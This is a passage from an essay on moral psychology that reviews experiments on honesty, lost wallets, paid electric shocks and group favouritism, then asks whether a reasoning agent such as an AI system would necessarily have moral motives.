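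The price formula can include a threat. Suppose the woman's aversion to breaking the arm is 60 units, so that she has no price. The man offering the money then adds a threat that she would give up 15 units of value to avoid. Apart from the money, accepting is now only 60 − 15 = 45 units worse for her than refusing, and she will do it for 45 × 1,000 / 5 = 9,000, or $9 million. If she would give up more than 60 units to avoid the threat, she will break the arm without being paid. Again, it makes no difference whether she was born with her aversion or learned it.

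Jobs need another explanation, because a clerk's wages are tiny compared with these sums. The most likely one is that the work causes the clerk little distress. A railway clerk who draws up the timetable for a deportation train may have a strong innate aversion to other people's suffering, but if it takes screams and tears to trigger that aversion, he won't feel it while working on a timetable. People with innate values can therefore take part in atrocities, even for an ordinary salary.

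Armstrong adds that people would quickly internalize the goals that a gunman or an employer imposes on them. If so, functional autonomy works as well for bad causes as for good ones. A clerk who began drawing up timetables to pay his rent might come to take pride in them and carry on when he no longer needed the money.

All this is a reason to doubt the confident claim that human beings in general have limits that no reward or threat could make them cross. It does not prove that everyone would do anything, since some people have let themselves be shot rather than obey.

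### What has to be unlearned

A weaker version of the argument does work. Something unlearned must determine what a person finds rewarding, at least to begin with. A girl may have learned to want money because it buys sweets, and to want sweets because her mother smiled whenever she ate one. But this series of explanations has to stop at something she found rewarding without having learned to.

This conclusion is equally true of people who would do anything for money, so it doesn't depend on anybody refusing a bribe. It also doesn't support moral nativism, because the unlearned reward function might or might not include the social drives that Byrnes proposes.

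The unlearned part may also be more complicated than it looks. Yudkowsky compares children to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs an innate sensor for cold and an innate way of responding to it, so its genes must contain more than those of an animal that always has thick fur. Similarly, a child who becomes kind or hard depending on how harsh her home is might have more innate machinery than a child who becomes kind wherever she grows up. Yudkowsky thinks that morality is made from a list of innate parts, and that the right experiences cause a child to assemble them. If that is true, people could be very malleable and still have a great deal of innate structure, although Chomsky's essay treats the two as opposites.

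The size of the genome limits how much the list could contain. Yudkowsky puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, and guesses that 90% of it does nothing and that a tenth of the rest is for wiring the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes, roughly as much text as a dozen novels. Both guesses could easily be wrong, but even 75 megabytes would be consistent with Byrnes's view that genes have room for a reward function but not for everything an adult values.

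So a being with no innate values could, in principle, have refused the million dollars if its upbringing had made breaking an arm feel so bad that no amount of money would make up for it. It is much less certain that a human upbringing could do this to a child who began with no concern for other people, since almost every child anyone has tried to bring up may have started with some.

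## What people refuse to do for money

A premise of the argument from reward is that people refuse to do some things no matter how much they are offered. Glaucon and Rousseau could only guess whether this is true. No ethics committee would let a researcher offer somebody a million dollars to break a stranger's arm, but economists and psychologists have offered people money to lie, give strangers electric shocks or let mice die, and counted how many refused.

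### Lies that nobody can check

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) designed a simple test of honesty. Each person rolls a die where the experimenter can't see it and reports the number. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earns that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earns nothing, so someone who cares only about money will report a 5 whatever she rolls. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but an honest group would report each number about a sixth of the time. If a group reports too many fives, some of its members lied.

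Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. About half were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns. To compare the studies, the paper scores each report from −1 for the lowest-paying to 1 for the highest-paying, with 0 for a report that paid what honest people would earn on average. If everyone had lied as profitably as possible, the average score would have been 1, but it was 0.234. In an experiment that pays up to $1, where honest people would earn 50 cents on average, participants would therefore take home about 50 + 0.234 × 50 ≈ 62 cents. They gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

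The average of 0.234 could come from 23.4% of people always claiming the top payment while everyone else told the truth, or from a larger number of people telling smaller lies, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of them were honest. Some people clearly told smaller lies, because in nearly all the studies with six outcomes, people reported the second-best one more than a sixth of the time.

The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and larger stakes made almost no difference. Abeler and colleagues infer that raising the stakes further is unlikely to make everyone lie as much as possible. That may be true, but $50 is far less than a million dollars. In the earlier price example, a woman whose price was $4 million would have refused both $1 and $50.

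Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why they tell the truth. In one, people drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws earned the higher payment. The share who falsely claimed a lucky draw was almost 30 percentage points larger with the 60% urn, where the claim was easier to believe. In another, a computer recorded what each person had really drawn, and people exaggerated less, even though the researchers had tried to reassure them that lying would have no later consequences. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. If so, promising the woman in the bribe example that nobody will ever find out still leaves her with a reason to refuse, because she wants to be honest.

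### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who, unlike laboratory subjects, didn't know they were being studied. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, they told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street, then left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent and held a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address, and nearly all held a key. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

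Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. The researchers also tried a larger sum in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. They asked members of the public and leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Reported (three countries) | Public's average prediction (US) | Economists' average prediction (US) |
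|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this. The effect of money didn't change meaningfully with security cameras, the presence of other people or, in the United States, state laws on lost property. The wallets that the researchers collected still contained over 98% of the money, so employees weren't returning the wallets and keeping the cash.

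Cohn and colleagues think people reported the wallets both out of concern for the owner and because they disliked seeing themselves as thieves. Concern for the owner would explain why employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key in it than one without, since a key is valuable only to its owner. The evidence for the second motive is weaker because it depends on what people say they would feel. In surveys, they said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference.

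If this is right, the price formula was too simple. It assumed that an act feels equally bad however much money is offered, but here the act seems to feel worse as the sum grows. Since the value of money in that formula levels off, a bad feeling that kept growing would eventually outweigh it, and a man who would keep $5 might hand in $5,000. A bribe may work differently, because a larger payment for breaking a stranger's arm doesn't hurt the stranger any more, whereas the owner of a lost wallet loses more when there is more money in it.

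The comparison between countries is much more doubtful than the effect of money. Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and China's was the lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that emailing the owner is a poor measure of honesty there, so they repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities and went back for the wallets. In *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Yan (2023) reported that only 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Many employees had apparently kept them safe for the owner to collect.

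Yang and colleagues also claimed that employees were more likely to keep wallets safe in more collectivist parts of China. *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, by three of the original researchers, Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, traced this result to a statistical error. The analysis included a separate term for each city as well as a measure of collectivism that had only one value per city, so it couldn't separate the effect of collectivism from other differences between cities. Changing which city served as the baseline, which should make no difference, turned the effect from significantly positive to significantly negative. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn ran 4,400 versions of the analysis without the error, and none showed a significant effect.

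Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.*, answered that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), explains that this doesn't remove the overlap, because every wallet in a city still has the same value for collectivism.

The objection to email still holds despite this mistake. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs...*, handed in wallets in Shanghai and Beijing with a code that employees could scan to reach the owner through WeChat, the messaging app that most people there use. Employees reported 59.3% of the wallets. The figure for moneyless wallets in the original study was 7%, although Hung and colleagues warn that the designs differ too much for a direct comparison.

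None of this undermines the finding that money makes people more likely to report a wallet, because an employee who never uses email won't email about a wallet whether or not it contains money. Yang and colleagues also received more emails about wallets with money. But about a tenth of the wallets with money that they recovered were missing cash, so some people did take money.

### The price of a stranger's pain

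Keeping a lost wallet is a minor wrong compared with breaking someone's arm. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) came closer to the bribe example in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, where people could earn money by causing pain. They put 160 people in anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver, and set the electric shocks at each person's pain threshold, so that they hurt but were bearable. The decider, sitting alone, made about 150 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The shocks were for the decider in half of the choices and for the receiver in the other half, but the decider always got the money. The researchers carried out one choice at the end and kept all the choices secret.

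*Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (PsyPost, 2014), a reprint of the university's press release, reports that people would give up an average of 20p to spare themselves a shock and 40p to spare a stranger one. On average, they needed 30p to accept an extra shock themselves and 50p to inflict one on the stranger. Most people cared more about the stranger's pain than about their own, which the researchers call hyperaltruism.

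Most people demanded more money to hurt somebody else than to be hurt themselves, but they would still hurt a stranger if paid enough. At 50p a shock, the average decider would give someone she had never met twenty painful shocks for £10.

Later studies suggest that hyperaltruism has more to do with reluctance to profit from someone's pain than with caring about others more than oneself. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, found the effect again, but also found that people were less willing to take shocks to earn money for a stranger than for themselves. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that hyperaltruism nearly disappeared when people accepted more shocks to avoid losing money rather than to earn it. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports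 that people who had taken the antidepressant citalopram were more averse to shocks, both for themselves and for others. If a drug or a change from gains to losses can alter what someone will do for £10, their refusal on one occasion is only a rough guide to what they would do on another.

People also tend to overestimate how much they would sacrifice. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) gave participants £20 and let them spend some of it, over twenty rounds, to reduce the shocks that another person would receive. These participants kept much more of the money than people who only imagined the situation said they would. When the researchers described the imaginary situation in more detail, including how much there was to gain, people's answers came closer to real behaviour. Anyone who feels certain that she would turn down the million dollars should therefore be a bit less certain, since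 she is imagining a sparsely described offer that involves no real money.

People aren't always kind when the choices are imaginary, however. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version of Crockett's experiment with imaginary shocks and imaginary money. People chose fewer shocks for the stranger in only 46% of trials, and fewer for themselves in 37%.

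The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) had participants choose between taking €10, in which case a healthy young mouse would be gassed, and taking nothing, which would save it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, so the experiment saved some of them. About 46% took the money. In another group, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. There, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

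Björn Bartling and colleagues later tested this explanation. They too found that people behaved less morally in a market, but the traders had repeated opportunities, whereas people outside the market chose only once. When people outside the market also chose repeatedly, the difference disappeared. Repetition could matter this much because a person with a 12% chance of giving in on any one occasion has a 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72% chance of giving in at least once in ten. Corrupt offers in real life also often come more than once, so the woman who turns down the million may have to keep turning it down.

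More than half of the people given a single choice refused to let the mouse die for €10. Many of them would presumably have accepted €10,000, but no one has tested this. The third step of the argument from reward, that people will not do just any act for reward, therefore has good support for small offers but almost no support for very large ones.

### Protected values

Some people say there are things they wouldn't do for any amount of money. A protected value, also called a sacred value, is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes sacred values as ones that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing them with money is wrong.

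People condemn someone for merely considering certain trades. Tetlock and colleagues (2000) told people about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a young boy's liver transplant or save the hospital a million dollars. People were outraged if he chose the money. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. When he instead had to choose between two boys who both needed the only available liver, they thought better of him for taking his time.

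This makes sense if, as argued earlier, people have reason to avoid friends who are calculating. People who refuse instantly may do so out of horror, but they also have a social reason to learn to refuse that way.

People probably don't give these values unlimited weight. If a woman thought no amount of money could justify any risk to a stranger's life, she could never drive to work, because each trip carries a tiny chance of killing someone. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people who claimed to have protected values often became less absolute when asked to think of exceptions, and were more willing to trade when the harm was small or improbable. Protected values may be better understood as rules against certain kinds of transaction, so a man who refuses to sell his vote may still forget to use it.

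People can hold to some protected values even when offered a great deal to give them up, at least in surveys. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about imaginary peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something important, such as land for the settlers or the right of return for the refugees. Some participants read only this deal. Others read a version that added a material benefit, such as money, or one in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

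People who thought a large enough benefit could justify the concession opposed the deal less when it included a material benefit, as an economist would predict. But among those who thought nothing could justify it, the added benefit increased anger and support for violence. This second group opposed the deal less when the other side made a painful concession of its own, even though they gained nothing material from it.

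In terms of the price formula, the offer itself made accepting feel worse. A person who already thinks it shameful to give up her family's claim to their village will find it more shameful to do so for money. However, people lose nothing by refusing an imaginary deal, and FeldmanHall's results suggest that some would be more flexible if the money were real. An angry refusal can also be a way to bargain for more, though this doesn't explain why a symbolic concession worked better than a material one.

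### Rewards that backfire

Payments can also reduce good behaviour when nothing sacred is involved. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $3) for being more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents kept coming late.

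Perhaps parents had been on time because they felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and may have worried that the centre would expel their child. Once there was a small fine, they may have concluded that the worst consequence was losing 10 shekels. This explanation also fits the lasting increase in lateness, because parents would remember how lenient the centre was. The study covered only ten centres in one city, so it can't show how often fines have this effect.

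Their other experiment from the same year is less open to this objection because it used payments instead of fines. Pairs of Israeli high-school students went door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they raised, paid from a separate fund, collected only 154, while pairs promised 10% collected 219. So a tiny payment seems to have replaced a better motive with a worse one, and a larger payment made up for most of the drop in collections.

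The effect may begin very early. Toddlers often help adults without reward, and Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) tested what happens if they get one. One group of 20-month-olds received a small toy each time they picked up something an adult had dropped, another received praise, and a third received nothing. The adult then kept dropping things but stopped giving rewards. Children who had earned toys helped about half the time, compared with over 80% in the other groups.

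Warneken and Tomasello think that toddlers have an intrinsic motive to help, which material rewards weaken. But the children who had earned toys may just have been disappointed when the toys stopped. Rats used to a large reward run more slowly for a small one than rats that have never had anything better, but that isn't evidence that the large reward weakened an intrinsic motive to run. The experiment also included only 36 children.

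Related studies have found similar effects, though none is an exact replication. Julia Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found that three-year-olds who had received material rewards for sharing later shared less than those who had received praise or nothing. Richard Fabes and colleagues (1989) found that rewards reduced schoolchildren's later helping, particularly if their mothers believed in using rewards. The link with mothers' beliefs suggests that a reward's effect on a child depends partly on what she has learned about rewards at home. If so, even the tendency of rewards to reduce helping and sharing isn't good evidence of an innate moral motive.

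### What the Brelands' animals did

Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, used his methods to train animals for advertisements and shows. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes animals that started to do worse at tasks they were being rewarded for.

One raccoon had to put coins into a metal box to get food. It learned to do this with a single coin, though reluctantly. With two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without dropping them, much as raccoons handle crayfish before eating them. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and at first did so eagerly. After several weeks, they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them into the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to carry four coins six feet, and wasn't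 earning enough food for the day. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". Once an animal associated the coins with food, it treated them as its species treats food. This is strong evidence against the idea that a trainer can use rewards to get any animal to do anything it is physically able to do. It supports Byrnes's point that someone who controls a reward doesn't control everything that affects the learner. But the pigs weren't refusing to work for food, and nothing about their behaviour was moral. An instinct can also make a person either more or less willing to do something for money, so an innate readiness for anger could make it *easier* to pay someone to break an arm.

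The Brelands had good reason to call the pigs' rooting unlearned. They knew they had never rewarded it, and the pigs did it even though they got less food as a result. Nobody has a comparable record of what had been rewarded in the people who handed in wallets or refused to let a mouse die. Before taking part, these people had spent years hearing that theft and cruelty are wrong, and had felt ashamed or proud of what they did. As the price formula implied, their refusals would look the same whether their aversion to such acts was innate or learned.

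The strength of a refusal doesn't show its origin either. Dislike of one's own pain is as likely to be innate as any motive, yet Crockett's participants would accept an extra shock for an average of 30p. Some of the settlers and refugees, by contrast, said they wouldn't give up their claims to particular land for any benefit. They may have been born with a tendency toward group loyalty, but somebody had to teach them which land was theirs.

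## Whether innate motives limit whom people care about

The strangers in most of these experiments were much like the participants, such as another volunteer in the same laboratory or the owner of a wallet with a shopping list in the local language. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people treat foreigners or enemies. Some writers think evolution has limited whom people care about. They argue that selection favoured moral motives because those motives helped people's relatives, partners and fellow group members. Our ancestors would have lost food and safety by caring about anybody else, and gained nothing in return. These writers conclude that people have little natural concern for foreigners and even less for animals, and that it is unrealistic to ask them for more.

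The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call people who draw this conclusion "evoconservatives". They quote the philosopher Stephen Asma, who writes that moral emotions "cannot stretch indefinitely" to cover strangers and animals, and Haidt, who writes that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish". The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner reach a similar conclusion about international law. Evoconservatives may claim that wide concern is only talk, that it can't last, or that it has already gone as far as it can. Buchanan and Powell reject all three claims, though they accept that attempts to widen concern will meet resistance.

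We can't infer what a motive is directed at just from why it evolved, as this argument requires. People probably evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar gave them energy, yet they also enjoy sweeteners that give them none. Buchanan and Powell imagine early humans living in tiny families and meeting almost no one but relatives. Kindness to everyone could then have spread as easily as kindness to kin. They doubt that early humans lived like this, but the example shows that selection for helping relatives could produce a motive to help anybody. For the motive to become narrow, people must have met outsiders and been worse off for being kind to them.

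### Altruism and war

War is one way that could have happened. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated twenty groups of foragers, each with 26 members per generation. Each person had one gene that made them altruistic or selfish and another that made them tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Only parochial altruists fought, because tolerant people had no quarrel with outsiders and selfish people wouldn't risk their lives for the group.

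Altruism and parochialism each leave a person worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but everyone in the group shares that benefit, so she gets back less than 0.001. A parochial person misses the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups. Within any one group, then, people who are both selfish and tolerant do best.

War can reverse this. When two groups meet on hostile terms, the chance that they fight equals the difference between their proportions of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid war. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other are fighters, the chance of war is 20%. If war breaks out, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing side's survivors also die (2.5 times the difference of 0.2), and the winners' children replace them.

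The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, only 4% of people were parochial altruists, 24% of meetings were hostile, and most people were tolerant but selfish. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread without the other. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of an estimate based on archaeology and studies of foragers, so the state didn't require an implausible amount of killing.

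People who were both altruistic and tolerant were rare in both states, which is some evidence against the idea that evolution made people kind to everyone. But the simulation doesn't include kin selection or reciprocity, so it can't show that altruism evolves only alongside war. Choi and Bowles also say there is no evidence that the two genes they simulate exist, and that teaching can redirect or even override people's hostility to outsiders. Parochial altruists became rarer when groups were larger or people moved between them more often, and both conditions are common today.

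It isn't clear how common war was when morality evolved. Buchanan and Powell report that no one has found human remains from that period with spear points embedded in them, and that the anthropologist Raymond Kelly dates true warfare to the rise of farming. They still think conflict between groups was important, partly because people everywhere now favour their own group. That inference is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can't also use ancient war as independent evidence that the favouritism is innate.

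### Infants and their own group

Infants seem to favour people like themselves. Katherine Kinzler, Emmanuel Dupoux and Elizabeth Spelke (2007) found that when a French speaker and an English speaker each offered a toy to 10-month-olds in Paris and Boston, the infants tended to take the one from the speaker of their own language. Neha Mahajan and Karen Wynn (2012) let infants choose between two foods and found that they preferred a puppet that had made the same choice. Hamlin, Mahajan, Wynn and Zoe Liberman (2013) found that infants aged 9 and 14 months preferred characters who were mean to a puppet with different tastes over characters who helped it.

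These studies used small samples, like the early studies of helpers and hinderers, so they need large replications too. There is also good evidence that experience affects whom infants prefer. Three-month-olds tend to look longer at faces of the race they see most often, but Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues (2006) didn't find this tendency in infants from Ethiopian families in Israel, who saw many faces of their own race and of another. Infants begin learning about language even earlier. Krista Byers-Heinlein and colleagues (2010) found that newborns preferred English to Tagalog if their mothers had spoken only English during pregnancy, but not if their mothers had spoken both.

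The innate motive may therefore be little more than a liking for the familiar, which would make most infants favour their own group because it is the one they know. A child who grew up among several groups might come to treat them all as familiar.

### A boundary or a slope

Favouring one's own group is also compatible with caring about everyone. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin (2006) asked people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, and to say how much money they would give up so that a particular person on it could have $75. The amounts roughly followed the formula

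v = V / (1 + kN)

where N is the person's place on the list, V is what someone would give up for a person at no distance at all, and k measures how steeply generosity falls. If k is 0.05, for example, the first person on the list gets 95% of V, the twentieth gets 50% and the hundredth gets 17%.

Under this formula, concern keeps shrinking down the list but never reaches zero, although in practice it may become small enough to amount to a boundary. Someone a million places down would get 0.002% of V. But Crockett's participants gave up more money to spare an anonymous stranger a shock than to spare themselves one, so the formula can't describe every kind of concern.

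Generosity also falls more steeply with social distance in some people than in others. Kruti Vekaria, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and Abigail Marsh (2017) found that it fell much less among people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. Such donors are rare, but they show that some people can care a great deal about strangers.

### Whether reasoning can widen concern

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning extends people's concern for others further than evolution did. His title has become a standard image for moral progress. According to Sauer, the dominant account of moral progress equates it with this widening of concern.

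Singer's explanation starts with disputes inside a group. A man who takes more than his share of the meat can't justify it to his neighbours by saying that he wanted it, because they wanted it too. He needs a reason they could accept, for example that he did more of the work. Once people are used to giving reasons that don't depend on who is speaking, somebody can ask why those reasons should stop applying at the edge of the village. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't know where it will take them. Darwin similarly wrote that once people sympathise with a whole nation, most of whose members they will never meet, only "an artificial barrier" prevents them from sympathising with all nations and races.

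But consistency doesn't always lead to wider concern. Suppose a man would give £50 to a hungry neighbour and nothing to an equally hungry foreigner. If this inconsistency bothers him, he could give to both, give to neither, or adopt the general rule that everyone should look after their own compatriots, which would leave the foreigner hungry. Reasoning will widen his concern only if he already cares about hunger and comes to think that nationality is irrelevant to it, in which case it redirects a motive he already had. Singer thinks people are uncomfortable with inconsistency, which may give reasoning some force of its own, but any of the three solutions could relieve that discomfort.

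De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) go further in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, using reason to defend universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". Evolution can easily explain why people favour themselves and their families, but equal concern for everyone is much harder to explain as an adaptation, because people who had it would have helped their competitors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think evolution undermines our reasons for believing in partiality but not for believing in universal benevolence.

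Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains partiality, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. The argument against partiality fails unless an evolutionary origin discredits a belief. But if it does, we also lose our grounds for thinking that pain is bad, and universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally without establishing that anything is good.

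Kahane's point is about whether beliefs are justified, but it also applies to motives. A being that didn't mind anyone's pain, including its own, could be perfectly impartial yet never help anybody. Kahane also warns against "comforting just not so stories", meaning confident claims that evolution can't explain some belief. Universal benevolence may not be an adaptation, but it could still be a by-product of sympathy and general intelligence.

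There is some evidence that moral arguments change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or charity, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases over about $5 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group. The students could also watch a video about factory farming, which may explain part of the change. Most of them presumably disliked suffering already, so the study is better evidence that reasoning can redirect concern than that it can create it.

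### Whether concern depends on safety

In their own theory, Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders with the defences of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour uses energy and makes swimming harder. Buchanan and Powell think that people similarly develop hostility to outsiders when they detect signs of attack, infectious disease or competition for food, and are less likely to develop it when they don't. Constant hostility would have deprived our ancestors of opportunities to trade, marry and form alliances with other groups, so selection would have favoured flexibility.

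On this theory, wide moral concern is a "luxury good" that is common only where life is fairly safe. People can lose it if danger returns, or if leaders persuade them that it has. Safety doesn't guarantee wide concern, however, because culture can be slow to change. Buchanan and Powell cite the honour culture of the American South, which probably began among herders who had to protect their animals without help from police and has outlasted those conditions.

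*Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016) says that people detect these threats as they grow up. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2014) tested more than 1,000 people with different experiences of war in Georgia and Sierra Leone. Those who were more exposed to war between the ages of about seven and twenty later shared more equally with their own group, but not with outsiders. War had little or no effect on people who were younger or older at the time. This fits both the idea of a sensitive period and Choi and Bowles's link between war and altruism within groups. But war didn't clearly make people treat outsiders worse, so the study isn't direct evidence of armour.

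Comparisons between countries support the theory less. Buchanan and Powell rely on a correlation between infectious disease and favouritism towards one's own group, but countries with more disease also tend to have weaker governments. Daniel Hruschka and Joseph Henrich (2013) found that the quality of government explained the favouritism better. Buchanan and Powell also cite experiments by Henrich and colleagues (2010), in which people from societies with developed markets divided money more fairly with strangers. But those strangers were generally anonymous members of the same community, so the experiments don't show how people would treat foreigners.

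Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) tested that more directly by having 18,411 people in 42 countries play a game in which each player could cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them. People cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, and to a similar degree across the countries, although some are much safer than others. Buchanan and Powell can reply that the game measured favouritism, which they expect to vary less than hostility. That reply is consistent with what they wrote, but it also means that safety may do little to make people treat foreigners as equals.

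Ordinary helpfulness varies much more. Robert Levine and colleagues (2001) tested whether pedestrians in 23 cities would return a dropped pen, pick up magazines for a man with an injured leg, or help a blind man across the road. Pedestrians helped 93% of the time in Rio de Janeiro and 40% in Kuala Lumpur. On average, people in richer countries helped less, though one would expect them to help more if helping were a luxury good. But the favours were small, and most were probably for people who looked like locals.

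### New motives or new incentives

Buchanan and Powell's main evidence that people can extend their concern is historical. They point to laws against cruelty to animals, the spread of human rights, and public spending on people too disabled to repay it. Humans had their present moral capacities for tens of thousands of years before any of this became common, so those capacities alone can't explain it.

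Moral concern may have widened only because incentives have changed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that wider concern is now prudent, because poor and oppressed people increasingly have the technology to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell answer that farm animals can't retaliate, and that the costs of global poverty fall mainly on the poor. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is also hard to explain by incentives. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

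But people can gain from helping those who can never repay them, because other people admire it. Secret ballots remove most of that incentive, yet in 2018 about 63% of California voters supported a measure requiring more space for farm animals. This suggests that many of them cared about the animals. It doesn't show that they cared very much, since a single vote has almost no chance of raising the price of the voter's eggs.

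Buchanan and Powell argue that even if incentives did explain the change, this would be a problem for evoconservatives, because circumstances would then limit people's concern more than a fixed human nature does. Their argument holds for behaviour but not necessarily for motives. A merchant who stops robbing foreigners because trade is more profitable may care no more about them than before, and he may rob them again if trade collapses.

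Buchanan and Powell accept that early dealings between groups probably depended on self-interest. Evolved flexibility could therefore explain why people make peace with neighbours they can trade with, but not why anyone would spend money to protect a calf. They explain that by people's ability to reflect on their moral rules and revise them, which raises the same question as Singer's escalator. Most plausibly, safety makes people less afraid of outsiders, and reasoning can then extend the dislike of suffering that they first felt for those close to them.

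## Whether every reasoning agent would have moral motives

If reasoning widens people's concern by extending a dislike of suffering that they already have, it might do nothing for a being that never had such a dislike. That being could be an intelligent animal, an alien or an AI system. If it could reason as well as the woman in the bribe example, would it have any motive to refuse to break a stranger's arm? The argument that it might have none goes like this:

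1. Human moral motives depend on drives that evolved in our ancestors.
2. Reasoning can't produce those drives or replace them.
3. So an agent that reasons well but lacks those drives need not have moral motives.

The conclusion is only that reasoning agents without moral motives are possible. The second step of the argument matters most, because the first step, that human moral motives depend on an evolved brain, is compatible with every reasoner having moral motives. Human arithmetic also depends on an evolved brain, but any good reasoner would agree that 7 + 5 = 12.

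### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined humans raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought these humans would still have a conscience. A woman who spared her brother on impulse would later feel that she had neglected a stronger and more lasting instinct.

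The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had controlled theirs partly by killing baby girls. His reply counts against the view that intelligence guarantees mildness, but a bee might still change her mind after thinking about what her brothers suffer. That probably depends on whether she already minds suffering. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that human virtue would not survive general acceptance of Darwin's theory, but even if she was right, that would not make the theory false.

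Darwin's bees have strong social instincts, so the example is evidence that the content of morality could vary, but not that a reasoning agent could lack morality altogether. A tiger with a human intellect would be a better test of that. Darwin thought that lions and tigers feel sympathy for their own young but for no other animal. An intelligent tiger could foresee how much its bite would hurt a man and remember his screams for years, but it would have no lasting social instinct to make it regret the bite.

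### Whether reason can motivate

Darwin began his chapter by quoting Immanuel Kant, who had asked where the idea of duty comes from. Kant's answer was reason, but Darwin looked for an answer in natural history.

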